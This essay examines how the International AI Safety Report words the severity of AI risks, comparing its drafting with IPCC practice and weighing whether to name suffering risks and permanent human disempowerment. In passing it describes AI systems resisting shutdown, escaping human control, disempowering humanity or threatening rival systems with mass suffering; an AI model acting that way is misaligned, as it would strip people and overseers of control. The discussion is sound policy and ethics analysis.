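The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the procedures for the interim and 2025 editions, formally gives the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". British officials have no vote on the wording, but they handle it through a secretariat based partly in the UK AI Security Institute, which collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.

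Governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring the members to agreement, and Bengio decides any point they can't agree on. Members can't block wording, but any who still disagree with the near-final version can add a differing view in a footnote or appendix.

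For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and then companies, civil society organisations, senior advisers and the panel read a consolidated draft. Bengio and colleagues considered the feedback and used it "where appropriate". In the interim edition, Bengio explained that he had deliberately excluded companies' input to avoid conflicts of interest, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers in 2025, and OpenAI joined them in 2026.

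Official descriptions of the panel's role vary. The UK government wrote that the panel had "overseen" the work on the interim edition, and the Chair's press release on PR Newswire described the 2026 edition as "backed by" it. In that edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only". No government had to agree to any sentence, including those on severity, but a reader of the press release might suppose that 29 governments had agreed that some experts are right to take extinction seriously.

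Every edition carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it. In 2024 and 2025 the disclaimer added that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair", which the 2026 edition softened to "does not necessarily represent". The report may therefore contain statements the Chair doesn't believe, even though the Chair has the final say over the wording.

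### The climate panel's method

When the UK government announced the drafting principles, it said they were inspired by practice at institutions such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) reports that Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers in 2026, told a meeting that the report was meant to be an IPCC-style evidence base.

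The comparison works for the IPCC's long chapters, which researchers write and others review, but not for the Summary for Policymakers, the part that most officials read. Governments approve that summary line by line in a meeting with the authors, aiming for consensus on every sentence. In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over which adjective should describe the human influence on the climate before they settled on "discernible". No government has that kind of power over the International AI Safety Report.

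IPCC authors also use likelihood terms with set probability ranges. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" at most 33%. They grade their confidence in a finding separately, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The 2026 AI report uses the phrase "sufficiently likely" without giving it a probability.

The IPCC has no equivalent list of words for severity alone. The nearest thing is a set of diagrams known as "burning embers", which use bands of colour to show how the risk to coral reefs, for example, rises with temperature. The criteria for the top band, "very high", are a very high probability of severe impacts, significant irreversibility or persistence, and a limited ability to adapt. Governments have approved summaries that contain these diagrams, in which persistence is part of the worst grade.

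Governments also approved the IPCC's 2021 summary, which warns that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" if emissions are very high, and labels the figure "low confidence". So a joint text can describe an extreme outcome precisely and still state how weak the evidence is. However, it is much easier to agree on metres of sea level than on how powerless people would become.

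The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different arrangement for the UN's AI panel. To gain political buy-in, it would have let an Advisory Council amend the wording of reports, with a two-thirds majority required for each amendment, and would have allowed notes of dissent. A single government could not have vetoed a sentence about extinction under this system, but a two-thirds majority could have rewritten it.

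### How caution gets into a sentence

Even without a government veto, all the contributors have to put their names to the same document. Several drafting habits make that easier and affect how the report describes the worst outcomes.

One way for joint drafters to handle an extreme claim is to attribute it to somebody else. When the 2025 and 2026 editions state that "some experts give credence" to marginalisation or extinction, the writers vouch only that the opinion exists, which nobody disputes. The body of the 2026 chapter cites six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that catastrophic outcomes are not. Those numbers don't show how common either view is, though a survey could help with that. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe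 disempowerment". That question combined extinction and disempowerment, so it can't show whether researchers consider one worse.

Writers who can't agree on a judgement can also report a range. The 2025 International AI Safety Report found that the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" in the next several years, a range that covers nearly every possibility. It then gave a firmer, conditional judgement that capabilities sufficient for loss of control in that time couldn't be ruled out if progress were extremely rapid, and were unlikely otherwise. The report could have treated severity in the same way. A sentence beginning "if people never regained control of these systems" could go on to describe what life would be like, and a contributor who thought the premise absurd could still accept it.

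Because the report needs citable evidence, an outcome that few people have studied will get few sentences, however terrible it would be, even if nobody wants it left out. The 2025 chapter, for example, concentrates on active loss of control, the better studied kind. The drafting rules allow sources that aren't peer-reviewed, since the field moves fast, but call for "only high-quality sources".

Avoiding value judgements is harder to trace to a rule. The procedures require neutrality on policy, but they don't mention ethics. The writers set aside one question of this kind in a footnote to the 2026 chapter. Under a table of capabilities such as deception and situational awareness, they note that their definitions "do not make any assumptions" about whether AI systems are conscious or sentient, or have subjective states. This is sensible in a chapter about behaviour, because a system could resist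 shutdown whether or not it felt anything. But it leaves the chapter with no basis for assessing the version of Outcome D in which the vast, miserable population consists of digital minds.

Finally, the writers can narrow the report's scope. In the interim edition, Bengio promised that the next one would discuss the global AI divide and the environment in more detail. The 2025 edition had a chapter on each, but the 2026 edition dropped both when it narrowed its scope, partly to leave broader concerns such as human rights and fairness to other assessments. But if those assessments describe different kinds of harm in different units, nobody compares the harms with each other.

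### What contributors write on their own

One way to test whether joint drafting softens the language is to look at what the same people publish without a hundred colleagues.

Bengio's public statements in September 2026 were much more alarmed than anything in the report. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate". He allowed that the future is uncertain and debated but stated flatly that "the severity of these risks is extraordinary", whereas in the 2026 report experts disagree about severity as well as likelihood. He also asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, which he could not have recommended in the report because it is policy-neutral.

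The speech is no more exact about outcomes. It lists three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. It does not use the word "extinction" or describe what would happen to people after they lost control. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control have their own chapters in the 2026 report, but concentration of power does not, even though the Indian technology minister's foreword lists it among the challenges that the report reviews. Bengio might have given it more space if the choice had been his alone.

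Joint drafting may not explain the whole difference. A speech is meant to persuade, and this one came nearly eight months after the report. The incident with OpenAI's agents happened in between, so Bengio may have become more worried. He was already worried by May, when *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he saw a danger of extinction within ten years.

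A better comparison keeps the date and the subject the same. In September 2026, the UN panel called the OpenAI incident a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control. Bengio's TIME essay that month, *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), described recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". A week later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). The panel's wording is the most cautious of the three. New evidence can't easily explain the difference, but the change of audience still could, because scientists often write more carefully in a report than in a magazine, even when they write both alone.

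Two other contributors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had described Outcome C, the permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future, before they joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. "Gradual Disempowerment", which they published in January 2025 with Jan Kulveit and three others, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxpayers and soldiers, for example, has to keep them reasonably content. Once AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and competition pushes them to rely on people even less. Citizens can't easily use the state to correct the economy if they are losing influence over both. The paper warns that even if no AI system rebels, this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and lead to "the permanent disempowerment of humanity",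 which it classes as an existential catastrophe.

The 2026 report gives this kind of scenario little more than a footnote. Its writers must have known the argument, since two of them, Douglas and Duvenaud, had made it. The comparison shows little else. The report doesn't credit sections to individuals, so the two may have worked on other parts, and they were in a team of more than thirty. The paper is also mainly a theoretical argument about a process that has hardly begun, so a review of evidence could reasonably give it little space.

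Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also joined the writing group, had published "AI-Enabled Coups" with Lukas Finnveden in April 2025. The paper describes how a small group could seize power with the help of AI systems loyal to it. That scenario is close to the version of Outcome C with a human dictator, which the report's definition of loss of control excludes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such fears are exaggerated. Narayanan has been a senior adviser on all three editions, and Kapoor was in the writing group for the last two. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They are more concerned about inequality,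 the decline of a free press, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy, which they argue matter far more than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan could presumably accept a chapter that presents extinction as the view of "some experts". But the 2026 edition doesn't follow their ranking either. It removed the chapters on bias and market concentration, kept loss of control and left democracy without a chapter of its own. If joint drafting had simply moved the text towards the sceptics, one would expect roughly the reverse. The edition seems instead to cover topics that everyone could agree left something to discuss, though this is an outsider's guess.

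### Dissent and criticism on the record

Both notes on the interim edition's "Differing views" page come from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers might conclude the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

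Seoighe's complaint about tone is the only formal objection on record that relates to severity. It doesn't seem to have made the next edition milder, since the description of the worst outcomes became more extreme. Companies had also begun reviewing drafts by then. If a government nominee or a company pressed for softer language about those outcomes, either the effort failed or the writers had started with even stronger language.

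Neither of the later editions lists a section for differing views in its contents, but this doesn't mean that everyone agreed. The 2025 edition says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and how to reduce them. The panel may have been satisfied, its members may have raised objections in meetings and then dropped them, or nobody may have thought a note was worth the trouble.

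The severity language has drawn less published criticism than one might expect for such a prominent document. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has called talk of AI as an existential threat "complete B.S.", but he was criticizing the idea rather than the report. Tucker and colleagues were concerned with the UN panel's brief, and with blame more than severity. Stix and colleagues criticized the 2025 definition of loss of control as unclear, rather than as too alarming or too mild.

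A critic who thinks the project too mild could cite the press release for the 2026 edition, whose six highlights cover capabilities, adoption, deepfakes, biological weapons, cyberattacks and safeguards, but not loss of control or extinction. The Chair's own office issued the release, so a government veto can't explain the choice. Perhaps the office expected journalists and ministers to pay more attention to things that were already happening.

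### The missing American nominee

The United States nominated Saif Khan of its Commerce Department to the panel of experts advising Bengio for the interim and 2025 editions. The panel list, as updated in July 2025, named Abby Warren, a lawyer in the same department. The list in the 2026 edition has no American. The US is the only country to have left since the 2025 edition, and its departure reduced the number of countries from 30 to 29. The foreword to the 2026 edition still gives a total of more than 30 because it counts intergovernmental organisations as well as countries.

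Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the US had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. "Sign" presumably means lending its name to the report through a nominee, since governments don't approve the text. The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked why the US had declined. The best explanation is probably a general retreat from international agreements. The US had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, and a year earlier it had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Officials may have disliked something in the report's content, but nobody has produced evidence that the wording about extinction, or any other sentence, was the cause.

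The absence of an American nominee probably had little effect on the text. A nominee could not have vetoed a sentence, and the writers already had the American comments on earlier versions. Experts at Stanford, Princeton, Harvard and MIT remained in the writing group, and the leading American AI companies reviewed the draft. The absence mainly weakens the report's authority, because most of the leading developers are American and officials in Washington can now treat the document as other people's work.

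### Do scientific assessments err towards calm?

Research on climate science gives one reason to think that a report like this would understate the worst outcomes. "Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?" (Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, 2013) compared past predictions with what later happened and found that scientists had underestimated several important changes, including sea level rise. It found fewer cases of overestimation.

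They traced this mainly to the values of science. Scientists admire restraint, scepticism and a lack of emotion, and a dramatic claim can seem to violate all three, even when the evidence supports it. Researchers may also lose more credibility for predicting a disaster that doesn't happen than for failing to predict one that does. If so, a group of scientists would lean towards milder statements even without government involvement.

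In 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future rapid changes in how the ice sheets flow into the sea, because the authors judged that the published research gave no basis for an estimate. They said so in the summary, but a reader who took only the numbers would have missed one of the most dangerous possibilities. Readers of the AI report's chapter on loss of control could similarly miss less studied outcomes, because the chapter mentions extinction but leaves those outcomes to a footnote.

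The tendency Brysse and her colleagues describe isn't a general law even within climate science. In 2007 the IPCC published a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which it withdrew in 2010 as an error. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. In 14 of them, the relationship between warming and its causes was consistent with what later happened. When researchers called for more work on catastrophic warming, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in 2022 that the field already gave too much attention to implausibly high emissions.

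It isn't clear how well any of this transfers to AI, though one episode fits. In his note to the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. But that was an error about capabilities, not directly about how bad an outcome would be. The incentives may differ too. AI companies can attract attention and money by describing their products as powerful enough to be dangerous, and Bengio acknowledged to the Security Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt. Climate scientists could also check their predictions against tide gauges and thermometers, whereas nobody can check a severity estimate for human extinction or permanent disempowerment in time for the result to be useful.

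### No public drafts

The IPCC publishes its earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once a report is finished, so a historian can find out who objected to a sentence and what the authors did about it. The UK government's principles for the AI report require the process to be open and publicly known, but they don't require anyone to publish drafts or comments, and none appear to be public.

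As a result, nothing on record shows that anyone proposed or removed a passage about suffering on a vast scale. The interim edition, the closest thing to a public draft of the 2025 report, has no such passage in its chapter on loss of control either. Some of the people who read drafts would certainly have known the idea. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues thank Anders Sandberg, who spent years at Nick Bostrom's former institute in Oxford, as an informal reviewer. It is unknown whether he or anyone else raised the idea.

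The simplest explanation for why the 2026 chapter on loss of control omits suffering risks is probably that nobody decided to leave them out. Few researchers work on these risks, much of their writing is philosophical, and the report has a narrow scope, so a writer could have omitted the subject just by following the rules on evidence and scope. This explanation is less convincing for the omission of permanent disempowerment, because by 2026 the writing group included people who had published arguments about it.

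## Arguments for and against naming outcomes worse than extinction

There may be good reasons to include suffering risks in the International AI Safety Report, even if nobody decided to leave them out. The published arguments come mainly from the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and from researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, two small organisations that study how to prevent extreme suffering. Most of this work is about research priorities, so applying it to an official assessment requires some reconstruction.

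### Fates worse than extinction

If a severity scale puts extinction at the top, no future with survivors can count as worse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor complain that the term "existential risk" groups extinction with futures full of suffering, and that people then use it as if it meant only extinction. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets win a utopia, others win suffering on an unprecedented scale, and buying more doesn't reliably improve the mix.

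Many people already think that some lives are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom said it was worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. The patients were mostly imagining these conditions, but the paper adds that some people who live with severe conditions have chosen euthanasia where it is legal.

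They extend the idea to whole populations with a deliberately simple calculation. A mainly happy life counts as +1, a mainly unhappy one as −1 and nobody at all as 0. A world with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones then scores −2 billion, which is worse than an empty world. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three outcomes:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, part of the population at some point suffers so much that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
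- In a *net suffering outcome*, people with mainly unhappy lives at some point outnumber those with mainly happy ones.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the unhappy outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live.

An astronomical suffering outcome can occur in a future where nearly everyone is happy. Althaus and Gloor imagine 10²⁵ unhappy beings alongside 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. Outcome D, a vast population living in misery for as long as anyone can foresee, is at least a net suffering outcome.

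Two papers from 2026 address governments more directly. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, published in July, urges policymakers to assess how AI systems affect suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* proposes checking whether measures against cyberattacks, bioweapons or extinction also reduce suffering, and changing them if they don't.

### Three routes to mass suffering

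Conflict between powerful AI systems could lead to an outcome worse than extinction. If two of them compete for resources and only one cares about suffering, the other could threaten to create huge numbers of suffering minds unless its rival gives way. The threat works only because the target is compassionate. The system making the threat would presumably prefer to win without carrying it out, but might carry it out anyway to make later threats believable. As a precaution, Baumann (2017) suggests research into "surrogate goals", which would make an AI system also care about something harmless so that an enemy threatens that instead. He acknowledges that it isn't clear how best to prevent suffering risks from AI.

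Lasting tyranny is another outcome that might be worse than extinction. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) gives sadism, hatred between groups and vengeful punishment as examples, all of which get worse when cruel people hold power. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* includes pervasive surveillance, repression and punishment by governments among its main scenarios. Past dictators needed soldiers and informers, who could refuse to obey, but AI might replace them. Sotala and Gloor also mention that future technology could let torturers keep prisoners alive indefinitely.

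A tyranny confined to Earth might be too small to count as a suffering risk, because the usual definition requires *vastly* more suffering than there has been in the past, including animal suffering. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) cites an estimate that 108 billion people have ever lived. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for 70 years, about 114 million would be born each year. It would take roughly nine centuries for as many people to live under the tyranny as in all of history so far. An official report that used the definition unchanged could therefore exclude a thousand years of worldwide torture. The term "lasting mass suffering", with a lower threshold, would suit such a report better.

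The third route is through digital minds, if such minds can suffer. Sotala and Gloor describe two versions. *Suffering subroutines* are programs that suffer while they do useful work, perhaps because something like pain is an efficient way to steer behaviour. *Mind crime*, a term from Nick Bostrom, is harm to simulated beings inside an AI system. For example, the system might create and destroy detailed simulations of people to study psychology. Sotala and Gloor cite one estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds.

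This suffering could happen without anyone wanting it. Baumann compares it to factory farming, which exists because it produces cheap meat, not because people dislike animals. People killed about 68 billion animals for food in 2012. Metzinger thinks artificial suffering would become commercially attractive as soon as it made AI systems learn faster.

Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument based on the comparison with farming. Ben West argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", so if growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, the cruelty could end without anyone becoming kinder. The economist Robin Hanson expects that digital workers copied from human brains would work most of the time but generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that both hopes depend on the most profitable option also happening to be good for wellbeing.

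### Too little evidence

Nobody seems to have published a full case for leaving these outcomes out of official reports. The five arguments below are reconstructed partly from the International AI Safety Report's drafting rules and partly from objections that advocates of inclusion try to answer.

A scientific synthesis needs evidence to summarise, and Baumann concedes that a conventional evidence-based approach to suffering risks is "not straightforwardly applicable", because the scenarios may have no precedent and researchers get no clear feedback on their predictions. He calls his own examples informed guesses.

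He replies, as do Althaus and Gloor, that mass suffering could come about in many unrelated ways, so the chance that at least one happens could be fairly high even though each may be improbable. For *n* independent scenarios, each with probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 scenarios at 1% each, it is about 18%.

This reply relies heavily on the scenarios being independent. Several of them assume that digital minds can suffer, and if digital minds can't, all of those scenarios fail together. The formula also needs a value for *p*, and at one in a million, 20 scenarios add up to only one in 50,000. The total can therefore be much larger than the probability of any one scenario and still be small.

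A better reply, reconstructed here, is that a report can include an outcome because it is severe without claiming that it is likely, as the chapter on loss of control already does with extinction. Surveys can collect opinions where observations are missing, but those opinions are still not evidence. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, one anonymous expert put the chance of catastrophic harm from "governance failure" at 40%, mainly because it directly causes other harms. A writer could report a similar estimate for mass suffering, as long as the expert's reason was included.

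### Two safety measures

Describing what follows a loss of control may be unnecessary, because preventing the loss of control prevents both extinction and mass suffering. Sotala and Gloor partly agree, and recommend general work on aligning AI systems with human values as one of the best ways to reduce suffering risks.

The argument works if a measure reduces every bad outcome by the same proportion. It can fail if measures also affect what happens when they don't work. In the following invented example, the chance of losing control is 10%, and either of two measures would halve it.

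| | Measure 1 | Measure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control | 5% | 5% |
| If people lose control: extinction | 50% | 65% |
| If people lose control: Outcome D | 10% | 0% |
| If people lose control: full recovery | 40% | 35% |

Measure 1 gives the AI system a detailed model of human values to pursue. Measure 2 leaves that model out and gives the system a modest fallback goal, such as buying time for its makers. Both are loosely based on ideas that Sotala and Gloor discuss. They cite the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a small error might be enough to make a system built to maximise what people value do the exact opposite. A system with no such model couldn't identify the outcomes that people would find worse than death. The example assumes that it would also have less reason to keep people alive.

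Suppose extinction scores 100 points and, because the scale stops there, Outcome D does too. The expected severity is:

- Measure 1: 0.05 × (0.50 × 100 + 0.10 × 100) = 3.00
- Measure 2: 0.05 × (0.65 × 100) = 3.25

A government that wanted the lower score would choose Measure 1. But if it considered D ten times as bad as extinction, D would score 1,000, which would raise Measure 1 to 7.50 and leave Measure 2 at 3.25. It would choose Measure 2 whenever D scored more than 150, or one and a half times as much as extinction.

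People who weigh suffering and happiness equally can also cross that line. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, can judge a vast miserable population to be as bad as an equally large happy one is good. If the happy future is worth +1 and extinction 0, then D is worth −1, so extinction is one unit worse than the happy future and D is two units worse. D therefore scores 200 points, and Measure 2 wins narrowly, 3.25 to 3.50.

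A scale that stops at extinction can still give the right answer. If both measures carried the same 50% risk of extinction, it would correctly favour Measure 2. It fails when the measure that prevents mass suffering carries a higher risk of extinction and people consider the suffering bad enough to outweigh the difference. The assumed 10% chance of D is also high. If it were 0.1%, Measure 1 would remain the better choice unless D was more than 150 times as bad as extinction.

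Trade-offs of this kind may also exist in practice. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which might help humanity survive but lead to a worse future if the survivors rebuilt with worse values. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), the philosopher Simon Knutsson concludes that people should generally use only those measures against extinction that don't increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Following that rule would require assessing the two risks separately.

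Controlling AI would not by itself rule out vast suffering, because a government or company could fill data centres with suffering minds while keeping its AI systems perfectly obedient. If those systems could suffer, the training that keeps them obedient might be part of the harm. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* warns of AI that escapes control with values much like ours, including our indifference to some kinds of suffering.

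### Moral judgements that governments don't share

Science cannot settle how to rank extinction against mass suffering. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, says the ranking depends on "difficult ethical judgment calls", above all on how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering.

Two governments could both expect the future to contain ten times as much happiness as suffering and still disagree about whether it is worth having. A government that weighs happiness and suffering equally will think it well worth having, but one that thinks a unit of suffering needs a hundred units of happiness to balance it will think it not worth having. Forecasts also vary. Some people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, which Althaus and Gloor considered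 far too optimistic.

People also disagree about why extinction is bad. Parfit thought it was bad mainly because all future generations would be lost. Knutsson thinks what matters is the death and suffering of those alive at the time. He sees no disaster in a planet that stays lifeless, since nobody is there to miss anything. It would be unreasonable to expect 29 governments to settle this disagreement, or to let an appointed panel settle it for them.

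But listing outcomes separately doesn't require anyone to rank them. Sotala and Gloor survey moral views and show that nearly all give some weight to preventing suffering. People with rights-based views, for example, would object that victims couldn't escape their suffering, and *prioritarians*, who care most about the worst off, would put those victims first. People disagree about how to trade off preventing suffering against other goals, but a report that stays out of policy doesn't have to make those trade-offs.

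Leaving an outcome out isn't neutral either, since readers will assume that the worst one listed is the worst possible. *An Anthology of Global Risk* recommends that scholars of existential risk openly state the moral assumptions in their analyses and make their judgements more democratic. One way to do this would be to describe each outcome and let readers weigh them. In a post about animals and AI governance, the Center for Reducing Suffering worries about increases in the "intensity, duration, irreversibility or scale" of suffering. Contributors who would never agree on a ranking could probably still describe extinction and Outcome D in those four terms.

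### Whether AI systems can suffer

The largest numbers in this literature come from digital minds, and nobody knows whether such minds are possible. Metzinger admits that there is no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains. He proposes four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

- It has conscious experience.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
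- Some of its conscious states are negative, meaning that it wants them to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real and can't step back from them.

If engineers could block any one of these four conditions, the system wouldn't suffer. Metzinger doesn't claim that meeting all four is enough for suffering. He also raises what he calls the metric problem. Even with an accepted theory, researchers would need to know what counts as a single episode of suffering before they could add episodes up on a severity scale.

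Metzinger takes all this as a reason to act now, though an official report could easily take it as a reason to wait. He thinks an "explosion" of artificial suffering could be dramatic and irreversible, and that it is unethical to run a risk of this size when it can't yet be calculated. In 2021 he called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He acknowledged that this plan has a problem, because the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it.

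*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's argument as resting on a "category error". The paper describes the feared outcome as "human-like suffering", though Metzinger expects that machines might suffer in ways people couldn't imagine. His reasoning does have a weakness, because nobody can tell whether a ban lasting nearly three decades is proportionate to a risk they can't estimate.

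Companies have since taken up the question, which was earlier discussed in philosophy journals. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that developers should start to prepare. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, argued that such concern was premature and dangerous, because systems that only seem conscious would mislead people.

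These disagreements are about whether AI systems can suffer, not how bad it would be if they did. A report could usefully tell ministers that the severity of some outcomes depends on an unsolved problem. It could also describe mass suffering without mentioning digital minds, since the version of Outcome D with human victims requires no new theory of consciousness. The drawback is that torture states on Earth are much smaller in scale than the scenarios that worry Baumann most.

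### The cost to credibility

A minister who finds a passage about trillions of suffering programs may stop reading and miss the chapters on fraud and cyberattacks. Long-term predictions about AI already draw suspicion. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) uses the word "narratives" for the arguments that human-level AI must lead to unimaginable powers and risks. Extinction is a more familiar idea, and famous scientists warn of it.

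*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a forum post, takes almost the opposite position. It suggests that AI leaders might slow down if they thought their own children could have to suffer under such a system, and that leaders who race ahead in the hope of living forever would find the bet much less attractive. This may be true, but it is a poor reason for a scientific report to include anything, because readers would be right to trust the writers less if they chose outcomes to frighten people.

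Althaus and Gloor give a different reply, arguing that people underestimate horrific possibilities because they avoid thinking about them. That might explain some of the silence, but it can't show that any particular scenario deserves attention, because people also avoid thinking about things that will never happen.

The credibility problem comes more from tone and length than from subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) defines AI existential safety as preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction" in moral significance, which allows for worse outcomes without describing them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) covers suffering risks separately from extinction but labels the passage an optional note. An official report could do something similar in a paragraph, without the detail about torture that makes some of this literature hard to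 read.

### Permanent disempowerment

The case for a separate entry is much stronger for Outcome C, in which everyone lives but humanity permanently loses its say over its future. That case doesn't depend on any claim about machine minds. Two editions of the International AI Safety Report already use the word "marginalisation", so adding the entry would mostly mean defining that term.

One objection is that disempowerment wouldn't last long, so Outcome C would mostly be a stage on the way to Outcome B. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes loss of control as AI disempowering humanity, "which likely results in human extinction", and presents this as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon.

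Even so, "likely" leaves some futures in which people survive. If four in five cases of disempowerment ended in extinction, the remaining fifth would still need a name. Disempowerment itself also matters to governments, because preventing it is their last chance to prevent what follows. People who have permanently lost power can't stop extinction or mass suffering.

The other arguments for silence are also weaker here. The evidence is largely theoretical, as in "Gradual Disempowerment", but history has many examples of peoples ruled by others without their consent, though none was permanent and covered all of humanity. Keeping AI systems under control wouldn't prevent the version of Outcome C in which a dictator controls them. And a definition seems unlikely to embarrass a report that already uses the word.

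People still disagree about how bad it would be to live comfortably without power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has a separate category for people who are "safe and materially comfortable but existentially adrift" because AI does everything meaningful better than they can. Someone could lose their purpose in this way and still have political power through voting, or lose all political power and still find purpose in family or music.

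Research on happiness helps a little with this. Sotala and Gloor mention studies in which people in the slums of Calcutta were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect, and others in which satisfaction depended on prosperity while day-to-day feelings depended more on needs such as autonomy and respect. People who were rich but powerless might therefore report being satisfied and still feel worse from day to day. But these studies measured people's control over their own lives, and no survey has been able to measure whether people would miss humanity's control over its future.
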